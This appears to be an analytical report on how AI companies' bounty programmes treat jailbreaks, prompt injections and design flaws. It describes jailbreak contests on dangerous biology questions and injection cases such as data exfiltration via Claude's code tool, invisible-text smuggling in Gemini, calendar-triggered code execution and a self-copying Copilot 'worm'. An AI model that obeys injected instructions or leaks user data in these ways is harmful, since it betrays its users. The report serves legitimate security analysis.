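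Anthropic then ran a larger contest from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do it with several jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions.

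Four teams passed all eight levels, but only one had a clearly universal jailbreak. Another had a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the teams $55,000, although the two advertised prizes came to $30,000. The organisers evidently had to use some judgement, even with a fixed set of questions.

Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for another round in May 2025. The round was again invitation-only so that staff could respond to submissions promptly. When it ended, the participants moved to an ongoing programme. Anthropic now pays them up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a model for testing.

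Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They can say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, the safeguards or any jailbreak, even a resolved one. Anthropic may use and publish the data they submit indefinitely. Under its ordinary bounty, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, provided that they coordinate the timing. Google's payments for bugs do not buy researchers' silence, according to Brown and Jaycox.

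People outside the programme have fewer options. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anthropic also accepts reports of such jailbreaks found on social media or public forums.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties are more like competitions with a single winning entry. *Agent bio bug bounty* (July 2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would defeat a ten-level biology and chemistry challenge in ChatGPT's agent. A month later, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt to get through ten questions and $10,000 for the first team to get through them with several prompts.

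In April 2026 OpenAI cut the number of questions to five. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to produce successful answers to all five from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to do this would receive the $25,000. OpenAI dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts but could make smaller awards for partial success. A nondisclosure agreement covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications.

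Fewer questions make a weaker test of universality. A prompt that works on 80% of dangerous questions has about a 33% chance of working on all five in a random set of five, and an 11% chance of working on all ten in a set of ten. OpenAI may have compensated by choosing harder questions, but outsiders can't check because the questions are secret.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI doesn't say whether later finders can also earn the full amount. The programme covers GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's later frontier models. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience.

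OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks and pays at most $7,500 for a report. But researchers OpenAI has admitted can earn $50,000, nearly seven times as much, for a successful jailbreak that concerns biology.

### Mozilla's price list

0DIN, a bounty programme run by the browser developer Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for a "guardrail jailbreak", which gets a model to produce restricted content, and as much as $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters. The scope includes twelve OpenAI models, nine Anthropic products and four Google models.

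0DIN also doesn't accept jailbreaks that get Claude models to discuss illicit substances, and for a few other models it excludes copyright violations as well. It prices extracting a system prompt at $100 but marks this category "N/A" for every model on the list.

| Programme | Date of rules | What the researcher must achieve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first round | August 2024 | New universal jailbreak in a high-risk area | Up to $15,000 |
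| Anthropic, public challenge | February 2025 | All eight levels, with one jailbreak or several | $20,000 or $10,000 |
| Anthropic, second round | May 2025 | Universal jailbreak on weapons topics | Up to $25,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing programme | Undated | New universal jailbreak on a set of biological questions | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Ten questions, with one prompt or several | $25,000 or $10,000 |
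| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Five questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, ongoing programme | July 2026 | Universal jailbreak of a set biology challenge | $50,000 |
| 0DIN | Undated | Restricted content from a listed model | $500 to $1,000 |

### What a narrow target solves

Google's objection that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session largely doesn't apply to the biology contests, because someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon in their own session puts other people in danger. Anthropic and OpenAI choose questions whose answers would be dangerous, so their staff don't need to work out from scratch why each jailbreak matters.

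Impact is harder to judge in fields where the same answer can help both attackers and defenders. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and classed the jailbreak as minor. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

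The cause of the suspension is disputed. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) blames a viral jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Hall wrote the article for 0DIN before Anthropic published its account. SecurityWeek reported a disagreement over whether one researcher's post about Fable 5 showed a jailbreak. Anthropic said it didn't, because a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Much of what 0DIN pays for probably wouldn't count as a jailbreak by that definition.

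Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and is developing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at 0. Staff can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

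In one of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale also helps explain the nondisclosure agreements, since a jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public.

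Google's claim that impact is hard to assess was fair in 2024, but it is becoming a weaker reason to exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, although its announcement doesn't mention rewards.

Offering a single prize for the first successful entry avoids the problem of duplicates, because nobody has to decide whether a later entry exploits the same weakness. But a second team may find a different weakness and earn nothing. If twenty equally skilled teams compete for $25,000, each can expect at most $1,250 on average, which isn't much for weeks of work. Anthropic avoids this by paying for each new universal jailbreak, but its staff then have to decide what counts as new.

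None of these contests limits the supply of jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against them. The most useful figures on how quickly the problem is shrinking come from 0DIN, which tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the suspension cut the test short, and all three leave out techniques that nobody has discovered yet. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on external testing.

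These results suggest that developers can block many jailbreaks without fixing them one at a time. They don't show that the number of jailbreaks is finite, and paying for all of them would be expensive. At 0DIN's prices, the 130 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 would cost $65,000 to $130,000, more than the roughly $50,000 Google paid for all its generative AI reports in the first year. 0DIN can use a large collection because it tests models against it and markets a scanner to other companies, while a developer has to do something about each jailbreak.

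Still, an endless supply of jailbreaks can't be Google's whole reason for excluding them. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, yet Google pays for reports of injections that harm a victim.

OpenAI's claim that nobody can directly fix a model safety issue also looks too strong now. Within three weeks of the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Adding a missing ownership check to the email assistant does no harm to honest users, whereas a new filter can stop some of them from doing legitimate work. If a developer responded to every jailbreak this way, its model might refuse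 too much to be useful, so it has good reason to concentrate on the most dangerous jailbreaks.

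## When does a design flaw count as a bug?

A company may pay for a report of a design flaw even if the product's code does what its author intended. Google and OpenAI both accept a "design or implementation issue" and judge it by who it could harm and how badly. Anthropic and Microsoft are less explicit, but both have changed products after researchers reported design flaws. Disputes arise when a company replies that the reported behaviour is intended.

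### Google's abuse risk

Google added abuse risks to its reward programme in 2018. Within two years it had identified more than 750 of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google increases bug bounty payouts abuse risk flaws* (2020).

Google's *What is an abuse risk?* gives the example of a social network app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. The feature works as written, but if the app sets no limit on lookups, a spammer can feed it long lists of contacts and build a database of users. A script that checks ten contacts a second would get through 864,000 in a day. With a limit of 1,000 lookups a day per account, the spammer would need 864 accounts to check as many, while someone with a few hundred friends would never notice it.

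The company keeps the feature and adds protections around it. Google contrasts this with an ordinary vulnerability, where a loophole needs a fix. Google took the same approach with Google Meet, its video-calling service. Google (2020) credited Martin Vigo's research on how an attacker might find the phone numbers and PINs that let people dial in to meetings with leading to further protections.

Google treats misuse of a product as an abuse risk only if the attack has a clear victim and either scales up or affects people's privacy. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as they stood in March 2025, a technique for changing a Google Maps rating with many undetected fake reviews qualifies, but a report that one particular restaurant probably has fake reviews does not.

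Google staff first decide whether a report describes a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or neither. Abuse risks go to product abuse experts in the company's Trust & Safety team. These reports can take longer to assess than ordinary ones, because staff have to examine the existing defences and work out what would motivate a real attacker. The reward depends on the probability of a successful attack and its impact.

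| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Impact covers privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, as well as the number of people at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs first, such as access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim is to notice. Neither depends on whether a programmer made a mistake. The white-text attack on the imaginary email assistant would probably score high on both, because the attacker needs only an email address, the victim sees nothing odd, and the stolen reset link gives the attacker access to an account.

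Google most often turns down a report because its staff don't consider the attack it describes critically severe. Reporters can reply with a more detailed scenario, and Google promises to read replies even on closed reports. The chance to reply matters more for design flaws than for code bugs, because the reporter of a design flaw has to persuade someone that a working feature is dangerous.

### OpenAI's test

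According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a report to concern a design or implementation issue in an active OpenAI product that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm. There must also be "a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations" to address the issue. SecurityWeek adds that flaws that let people get past OpenAI's protections against abuse are in scope.

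The white-text attack would meet OpenAI's criteria if the assistant were an OpenAI product, because an attacker can use it to take over an account and the researcher can recommend that the assistant ask for confirmation before it emails a new address. If the researcher sent the same recommendation without the attack, OpenAI would probably class it as a request for a general product improvement, which it doesn't reward.

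OpenAI's condition about mitigations is unusual. Google will accept an abuse risk and then work out its own protections, whereas OpenAI wants a visible route to a remedy, which may penalise reports of the deepest flaws. Suppose a researcher concludes from the white-text attack that the model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. The diagnosis is correct, but the only full remedy is a better model, which can't be reduced to a short list of steps. A researcher who describes the same attack as a missing confirmation step is more likely to be rewarded, even though adding that step would leave the underlying weakness in place.

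The general test, as ITPro describes it, also requires an attacker. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's clause on other harmful behaviour by agents, which doesn't mention one, so it is unclear whether an agent that deletes its user's files without any prompting would qualify.

Flaws outside the listed categories may still qualify under the case-by-case clause, which requires "direct paths to user harm" and a discrete remedy. Suppose the email assistant had a share button that sent a private thread to everyone in the user's address book unless the user changed a setting. No attacker is involved, and the code works, but the harm is direct and the remedy is to change a default. This report seems a good candidate, although OpenAI hasn't published examples of what it has accepted under the clause.

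### Two design questions in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has read-only permission by default. It asks before it edits files, runs tests or executes commands, and the user can approve each action once or allow it automatically. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *How we approach security* makes users responsible for checking proposed code and commands before they approve them.

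Anthropic treats bypasses that let a command run without the prompt as vulnerabilities. But under its policy of 7 May 2026, it will probably close many new reports of them as duplicates of a broader fix it has not finished.

A researcher could therefore find a bypass that nobody else knows about and still earn nothing. Anthropic has a reasonable case for this, since it would be wasteful to pay separately for many flaws that one redesign will close. But the bypasses still work until the redesign arrives, and researchers have less reason to look for them. Researchers also can't easily tell whether the redesign will fix the bypasses they found.

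Anthropic is stricter about auto-accept-edits mode, in which Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking. If other software on the computer later runs one of those files, Anthropic doesn't consider that a vulnerability and says the user who turned the mode on is responsible.

How much that user has agreed to is debatable. Anthropic's documentation described the mode as accepting edits in batches but keeping the prompts for commands with side effects, so a user could reasonably conclude that nothing would run without a prompt. But programmers often set up tools that run a project's files automatically, for example to repeat the tests whenever a file changes, so an edit can have the same effect as a command. The user who agreed to the edit may never have considered this.

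A complete fix would be difficult, though, because Claude Code can't predict what every other program will do with a file, and a prompt before each edit would defeat the purpose of the mode. Anthropic promises that Claude Code won't write outside the folder where the user started it unless it has explicit permission, so a report that it wrote there without permission would probably still count despite Anthropic's exclusion.

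### Data leaving Claude

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a weakness in Claude's code-running tool, which had recently gained internet access. The default setting, "Package managers only", restricted the tool to a short list of approved addresses, most of which distribute software and one of which belonged to Anthropic. Rehberger explained in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that instructions in a malicious document could make Claude send the user's private data through Anthropic's address to the attacker's Anthropic account.

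Rehberger filed the report on 25 October. Anthropic closed it an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed and wrote, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Anthropic changed its position after he published the findings, as SecurityWeek also reported. By 30 October it had confirmed that attacks of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report, which it blamed on a problem in its process.

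The original decision is understandable if an analyst looked only at the model. Claude had followed bad instructions, much as it does in a jailbreak, and Anthropic's bounty excludes problems with model responses. Anthropic's documentation also warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to monitor it and stop it if necessary. But the user hadn't asked for anything forbidden or chosen a risky setting. The data moved from one customer's account to another's, and Rehberger proposed a narrow fix, letting the tool communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

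Anthropic treated an earlier report by Rehberger about a similar design choice differently. Claude Code had a list of commands that it ran without asking, and some of them could leak data over the network. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger recommended taking four commands off the list. Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025, quickly rated its severity 7.1 out of 10, and reported a fix 11 days later. In both cases, Anthropic's developers had listed as a safe exception something that turned out to be unsafe. The later report probably fared worse because it looked like a complaint about the model.

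Reopening the report did not lead to a quick fix. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor found that the same route worked in Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general users, and wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. Researchers at Oasis Security later used the route in a longer attack. According to VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data and redirected users*, Anthropic had by then fixed the prompt injection that began the attack but was still working on the other parts.

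PromptArmor also objected to the advice that users should watch for suspicious actions. It agreed with the programmer Simon Willison that this is unfair to people who don't program. An ordinary user may not recognise a suspicious network request, so a warning in the documentation is weak evidence of consent.

### Google's public keys

Google made a similar reversal a month later, in a case that needed a much larger repair. Developers who put a Google map on a website include an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's project making the request. Google had recommended making such keys public. After it launched Gemini, some of the old keys began to work for that too. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets, but then Gemini changed the rules* describes keys that had "silently gained full access to a sensitive API" although their owners had done nothing. A stranger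 who copied one from a web page could reach private data or run up charges.

Truffle Security, which looks for leaked credentials, reported this on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. That was true in a narrow sense, because the keys identified projects as Google had designed them to. Truffle objected and sent examples from Google's infrastructure, including keys on the websites of Google products. On 2 December Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised its severity. The Stack's *Banks* reported that Google eventually called it a tier 1 vulnerability and was still working on the root cause in early February 2026.

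A small patch could not fix the weakness, which came from using one kind of key both as a public label and as a secret password. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* explains that Google decided to replace its standard keys with a new type. Gemini started rejecting keys with no restrictions on their use, and Google planned for it to reject all standard keys by September 2026. The original classification, "Customer Issue", had implied that developers were careless with their keys, which was hard to maintain once Truffle had found Google doing the same thing.

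### Invisible text in Gemini

Google didn't change its mind about a report on "ASCII smuggling" from Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail. ASCII smuggling hides text in characters that a computer can read but a person can't see. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* gives the example of a calendar invitation whose title looks normal to the recipient while Gemini reads something else. Gemini may then give its user false information about the event.

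According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, Markopoulos reported the weakness in September 2025, and Google dismissed it as social engineering, which works by deceiving a person. In *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, TechRadar took this to mean that the user is responsible for avoiding the attack.

Google's position is more consistent with its own rules than the headlines suggest. Under its March 2025 rules, a prompt injection that the victim can't see qualifies if it changes the victim's account or property, or if it affects a tool whose answers lead to decisions that directly affect users. If Gemini only repeats a false statement, the victim still has to believe and act on it, and Google could argue that the same is true of an ordinary deceptive email.

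But people can be suspicious of a deceptive email because they can read it and see who sent it. Here the false statement comes from the user's own assistant, and the user can't inspect the text behind it. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for noticing invisible characters.

A remedy was also available. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, while DeepSeek and Grok did not. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes defences against one group of these characters. The group occupies 128 consecutive positions in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Some of the characters have legitimate uses in special sequences, so a developer who strips them all out may break a few symbols, but that is a small drawback compared with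 retraining a model. Google therefore can't have refused because the repair was difficult, and BGR's account suggests that it didn't think a change would protect its users.

### Commands on the user's own computer

Anthropic has twice declined to change how MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools, handles powerful actions. One dispute concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that use MCP to let Claude work with other software on a user's computer.

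The security company LayerX found that a single calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code. When the user asked Claude to check recent events and take care of them, Claude treated the request as permission to carry out instructions in one of the events. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that the victim didn't have to confirm anything. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

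Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model is a list of the attackers and dangers that a product's designers set out to defend against. The reply describes what Anthropic chose to protect, but leaves open whether it chose well. A user who installs one extension to read a calendar and another to run code has agreed to each separately, but it's a stretch to say they have also agreed to let anyone who can send a calendar invitation run code.

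Anthropic could require confirmation whenever outside text leads to a high-risk action. The Decoder presents the dispute as a conflict between security and usefulness, and an assistant that kept stopping for permission would be less convenient. Still, LayerX's report would probably pass OpenAI's general test, because it describes a design issue in an active product, an attacker, material harm and a plausible mitigation.

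OX Security's complaint was about the software kits that developers use to build MCP products. An AI application can use MCP to start another program on the same machine, using a command stored in a configuration setting. The kits run whatever command the setting contains. If a developer lets strangers influence the setting, those strangers can run commands on the developer's server. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the company calls this "an architectural design decision" that every developer who uses the kits inherits.

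OX ran commands on six live platforms and repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol itself. By OX's account, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected" and that developers were responsible for checking the input. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* also reports the refusal. Anthropic left the protocol unchanged, and OX made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. Of the ten products in OX's published table, three had a patch.

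The security company ARMO defended Anthropic's view, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. ARMO argued that starting an MCP program is no more dangerous than installing any other software package, and that teams should check both with the same care. Patch Day Alert found the argument technically sound but beside the point, because so many developers had made the same mistake with the default settings.

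ARMO's comparison works when a developer chooses the command, since the feature is meant to run a chosen program, but not when a stranger supplies the command through a web form. The dispute is about who should prevent that, and there is a good case for putting the protection in the shared kit, where one change could help thousands of projects.

OX's remedy may be less complete than OX claims. It suggested that the kits accept only an approved list of commands, or only programs described in advance in a manifest, and said either change would "instantly" protect every project that depends on the kits. But Upsonic, a product in OX's own table, already had an approved list, and OX records a way around it. Projects would also be protected only after their developers installed the new version. OX addressed its demand to Anthropic, which had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025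 and no longer owns the standard alone.

### What decided the disputes

The table compares what the user or developer had chosen in each case with the repair that was available.

| Report | What the user or developer had chosen | Available repair | Vendor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving Claude | The default network setting | Limit the tool to the user's own account | Anthropic rejected it, then accepted it |
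| Google's public keys | To publish a key, as Google recommended | A new type of key | Google called it intended, then a bug |
| Invisible text in Gemini | To let Gemini read calendar entries | Filter out the hidden characters | Google refused |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | To install extensions and give Claude a vague request | Confirm high-risk actions | Anthropic refused |
| MCP software kits | To let outside input reach a command setting | Restrict which commands can run | Anthropic refused |

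Whether a fix was limited in scope doesn't explain the results. Google refused to add a filter that would probably have been easy to add, yet it agreed to replace a whole system of keys.

Responsibility explains them better. Rehberger and Truffle could show that people had followed the vendor's default or advice, and that a stranger had then gained access to something of theirs. In the other three cases, the vendor could point to a decision by someone else, such as a user who believed a false statement or a developer who didn't check an input. Microsoft's Copilot rules include a similar general exclusion for vulnerabilities "based on user configuration or action", which typically earn nothing.

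These are only five cases, and they are not a random sample, because researchers have more reason to publicise a refusal than a routine repair. Much of the evidence about the vendors' reasons also comes from the people they turned down. Even so, the pattern gives vendors a lot of power, because a company that writes the default settings, the warnings and the threat model can decide in advance what its users have accepted.

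It also matters whether the attack reaches another person. The engineer John Russell reported four issues in Microsoft's Copilot, one of which exposed its system prompt. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* reports that Microsoft dismissed all four because they didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability. Microsoft's bounty rules exclude leaks of the system prompt and injections that affect only the attacker, so at least the system prompt report had little chance of being accepted.

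The other case involved hidden instructions in a Word document. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot alter a report and copy those same instructions into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. The harm spreads to people who never dealt with the attacker. Microsoft issued two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw.

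## What happens to a proposal that shows no attack?

A design proposal without a demonstrated attack almost never earns money from an AI company's bounty programme and rarely earns public credit. OpenAI has the plainest rule. When it opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it said that the programme rewards bug fixes and that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", ITPro reported.

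A suggestion, however precise, doesn't demonstrate the material harm by an attacker that OpenAI also requires. This includes specific improvements that might not count as "general", such as making the imaginary email assistant ask its user before it writes to a new address.

OpenAI's older rules probably led to the same result. In July 2024 OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability "that leads to a code or configuration change". The suggestion to add a confirmation step could lead to a code change, but it isn't a vulnerability report. A researcher who reported a real flaw could also go without credit if OpenAI decided to tolerate the flaw or only warn users about it.

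Other promises of credit also depend on a confirmed flaw. OpenAI credits reporters on request in its security advisories. Under its February 2025 rules, Google lists people on a public leaderboard if it files an internal security bug after their report. Microsoft may acknowledge a Copilot researcher whose unpaid report leads to a vulnerability fix. If one of these companies added the confirmation step a year later as an ordinary feature, it would have no advisory to publish and no security bug on file, so the person who suggested the step would have no claim to credit.

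### How Chromium sorts a report

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes its engineers' instructions for sorting security reports. *Security Shepherd* is more explicit about rejection than the AI companies' bounty rules. Two engineers, called shepherds, are on shift at any time, and hundreds of reports arrive each week. If 300 arrived in a week and each shepherd worked 40 hours, they would have an average of 16 minutes per report, including time to reproduce the serious ones.

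A shepherd first skims the report to see whether it plausibly describes a real bug in Chrome. If it doesn't, the shepherd closes it as "WontFix". If the bug is in someone else's software, the shepherd also directs the reporter elsewhere.

The shepherd then considers whether the bug has security consequences. If it is probably real but doesn't endanger users, the shepherd converts it to an ordinary bug and removes the restrictions on who can see it.

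The shepherd checks for evidence next, before trying to reproduce the problem or even understand it. A report that an attacker can run code needs a proof of concept, and one about a deceptive display needs a short video. If the evidence is missing, the shepherd closes the report and notes what it lacked. The reporter can file a new one.

Chromium places the burden of proof "primarily on the reporter" at this stage. A demonstration of "weird behavior" isn't enough. Written steps sometimes let a shepherd reproduce a crash, but they don't generally show whether an attacker could exploit it. Shepherds in doubt should lean towards closing a report, because most incoming reports aren't valid security bugs and each invalid one takes time away from the valid ones.

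Reports that pass this screening receive a severity rating. Shepherds try to reproduce bugs of medium severity or higher and then assign them to an engineer. They don't try to reproduce low-severity bugs.

Suppose someone suggests that Chrome warn people before they type a password into a site they have never visited. Chrome works as intended without the warning, so a shepherd would probably close the suggestion after skimming it. A more generous shepherd might convert it to an ordinary bug, which would be safe to publish because it contains no attack. That would be better for its author, because the engineers responsible for that part of Chrome could find it in the public tracker, though Chromium wouldn't have promised to act on it.

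A stranger's idea for a warning might also wait a while before anyone skims it. Chromium advises shepherds to look first at reports from corporate security teams or from people who have found valid bugs before, and at claims that would be severe if true.

### Missing layers of hardening

Chromium also publishes *Security for Agents*, its advice for AI agents that search its code for bugs. It requires every security report to explain how an attacker can take certain steps to make Chromium do something that harms the user. If an agent can't clearly describe both the steps and the harm, it doesn't have a security bug report.

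The advice lists "non-bugs", including "Architectural weaknesses or missing layers of hardening / mitigation", attacks that need physical access to a device, and crafted prompts that make Chromium's AI features produce harmful output. Chromium does not consider anything on the list a security bug, however easy it is to trigger.

Chromium says in a note to human readers that this guidance is not part of Chrome's reward rules, so it does not prove that Chrome's reward panel would refuse a particular report. It is better evidence of what Chromium's security staff regard as a bug.

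If agents take the entry on hardening literally, it excludes too much. One more layer of defence would have stopped almost any successful attack, so almost any vulnerability could fit the description. Chromium presumably means that a missing layer isn't a bug by itself. If an attacker can use the gap to harm someone, the report should describe the attack and include the missing layer as part of the explanation.

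The same list shows how valuable hardening can be. It excludes certain "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up, and which attackers can sometimes exploit to run their own code. Chromium has a protection called MiraclePtr that makes many of these errors much harder to exploit, and Chromium no longer counts the protected ones as security bugs. MiraclePtr therefore did more than a patch for any single error could have. But if an outsider had proposed it beforehand, the proposal would have been a non-bug under the current guidance, because it described a missing layer of hardening.

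Google's abuse team wants to hear about missing protections, but it also asks for an attack scenario that could lead to significant harm. In its March 2025 rules, Google explained that abuse risks arise when a product lacks "sufficient guardrails" against malicious use. This sounds like the opposite approach, but the two are closer in practice because a reporter to Google must still show how the missing guardrail could lead to harm.

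### Anthropic's proof requirement

Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 requires reporters to validate every vulnerability and provide a working proof of concept. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports as "Not Applicable" if they come from automated scanners or were written by an AI. That rule doesn't cover theoretical reports written by people, but they would still lack the required proof of concept.

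Anthropic also excludes "general security or email best practices" without a working proof of concept. This exclusion is probably its nearest equivalent to Chromium's entry on hardening. Suppose someone notices that an Anthropic website doesn't use a recommended encryption setting. The advice to turn it on may be good, but it can be considered for a bounty only if the reporter shows an attack that the setting would prevent.

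Anthropic (2026) closed its separate, unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports on 7 May and directed people to the bounty instead. The closure made little difference to design proposals that show no attack, because the unpaid programme's final rules already required a working proof of concept.

### Paying for a warning

Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. Programmes rarely pay for changes that aren't code. A mere suggestion about the documentation doesn't seem to qualify, because Anthropic requires proof with every submission.

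Google's general rules of February 2025 included a similar payment of $100 to $500 for reports of incorrect documentation that was likely to lead users into an insecure state. Google offered only public credit for reports of other errors and gaps in its documentation.

Microsoft generally excludes vulnerabilities that it addresses through documentation alone, and it applied the same exclusion at a hacking event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026. The reward therefore depends on a choice that the researcher doesn't control. If two researchers found equally dangerous settings, and Microsoft changed one but only published a warning about the other, only the first researcher would have a good chance of payment. Anthropic's $100 reduces that unfairness, but not by much if the bounty would have been several thousand dollars.

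### Microsoft's refusal of ideas

Microsoft goes further than OpenAI, which only refuses to pay for unsolicited ideas. The "Unsolicited ideas" clause in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (terms of 20 November 2026) says that, apart from bounty submissions, the company "does not consider or accept unsolicited proposals or ideas", including product feedback and improvements. Microsoft also gives no assurance that it will keep them confidential.

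The exception covers submissions, which is Microsoft's word for the vulnerabilities and exploitation techniques that people send it. If a researcher reports an attack and recommends a confirmation step, the recommendation is presumably part of the submission, so staff can consider it. The clause applies when a customer sends the same recommendation without reporting an attack.

Microsoft probably has a legal motive. A company that studies an outsider's idea and later releases something similar may face a claim that it copied the idea. Microsoft guards against the same problem in vulnerability reports by having submitters acknowledge that it may already have developed similar material and waive any claims arising from the resemblance. If that is the main reason for the clause, the quality of a proposal would not affect how Microsoft treats it.

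Microsoft must be more open to feedback than the clause suggests. At the Microsoft 365 Copilot event, it asked researchers to click the thumbs-down button under the assistant's response and to explain in their reports how they would expect the system to behave. A researcher could answer that the assistant should have asked for permission before sending an email, and Microsoft would then receive a design proposal as an ordinary part of a vulnerability report.

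Microsoft may also pay a partial bounty for a vulnerability report without a functioning exploit, and may pay more if the researcher supplies the exploit within 90 days. But the report still has to identify a vulnerability, so a design proposal that identifies none can't earn a partial bounty as incomplete research.

### Google's attack scenario

Google's general rules of February 2025 had no comparable clause about ideas, but they required a valid attack scenario, which Google called "a critical element of vulnerability research". Google judged reports by demonstrated rather than potential impact.

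The AI programme that Google opened in October 2025 has a similar requirement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, reporters must verify their findings and demonstrate, in plain language, a clear threat, risk or vulnerability within the programme's scope. A customer could describe a risk without attacking anything, but demonstrating one is harder. Google would probably expect at least a credible account of what an attacker would do and whom that would harm.

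Google's general rules offered $500 for reports of non-technical problems, such as an employee accidentally sharing a confidential document with the public. Google will therefore pay for some reports that don't lead to a code fix, but in this example something has already gone wrong, while a proposal concerns something that might go wrong later.

### Where companies send other reports

Companies have several other channels for reports that don't belong in a bounty programme. The "reply" column covers only what the companies promise in their rules, and staff may reply even when the rules don't promise it.

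| Company and date of rules | Channel | Intended use | Promised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Model behaviour form | Jailbreaks, false statements and other model issues | None |
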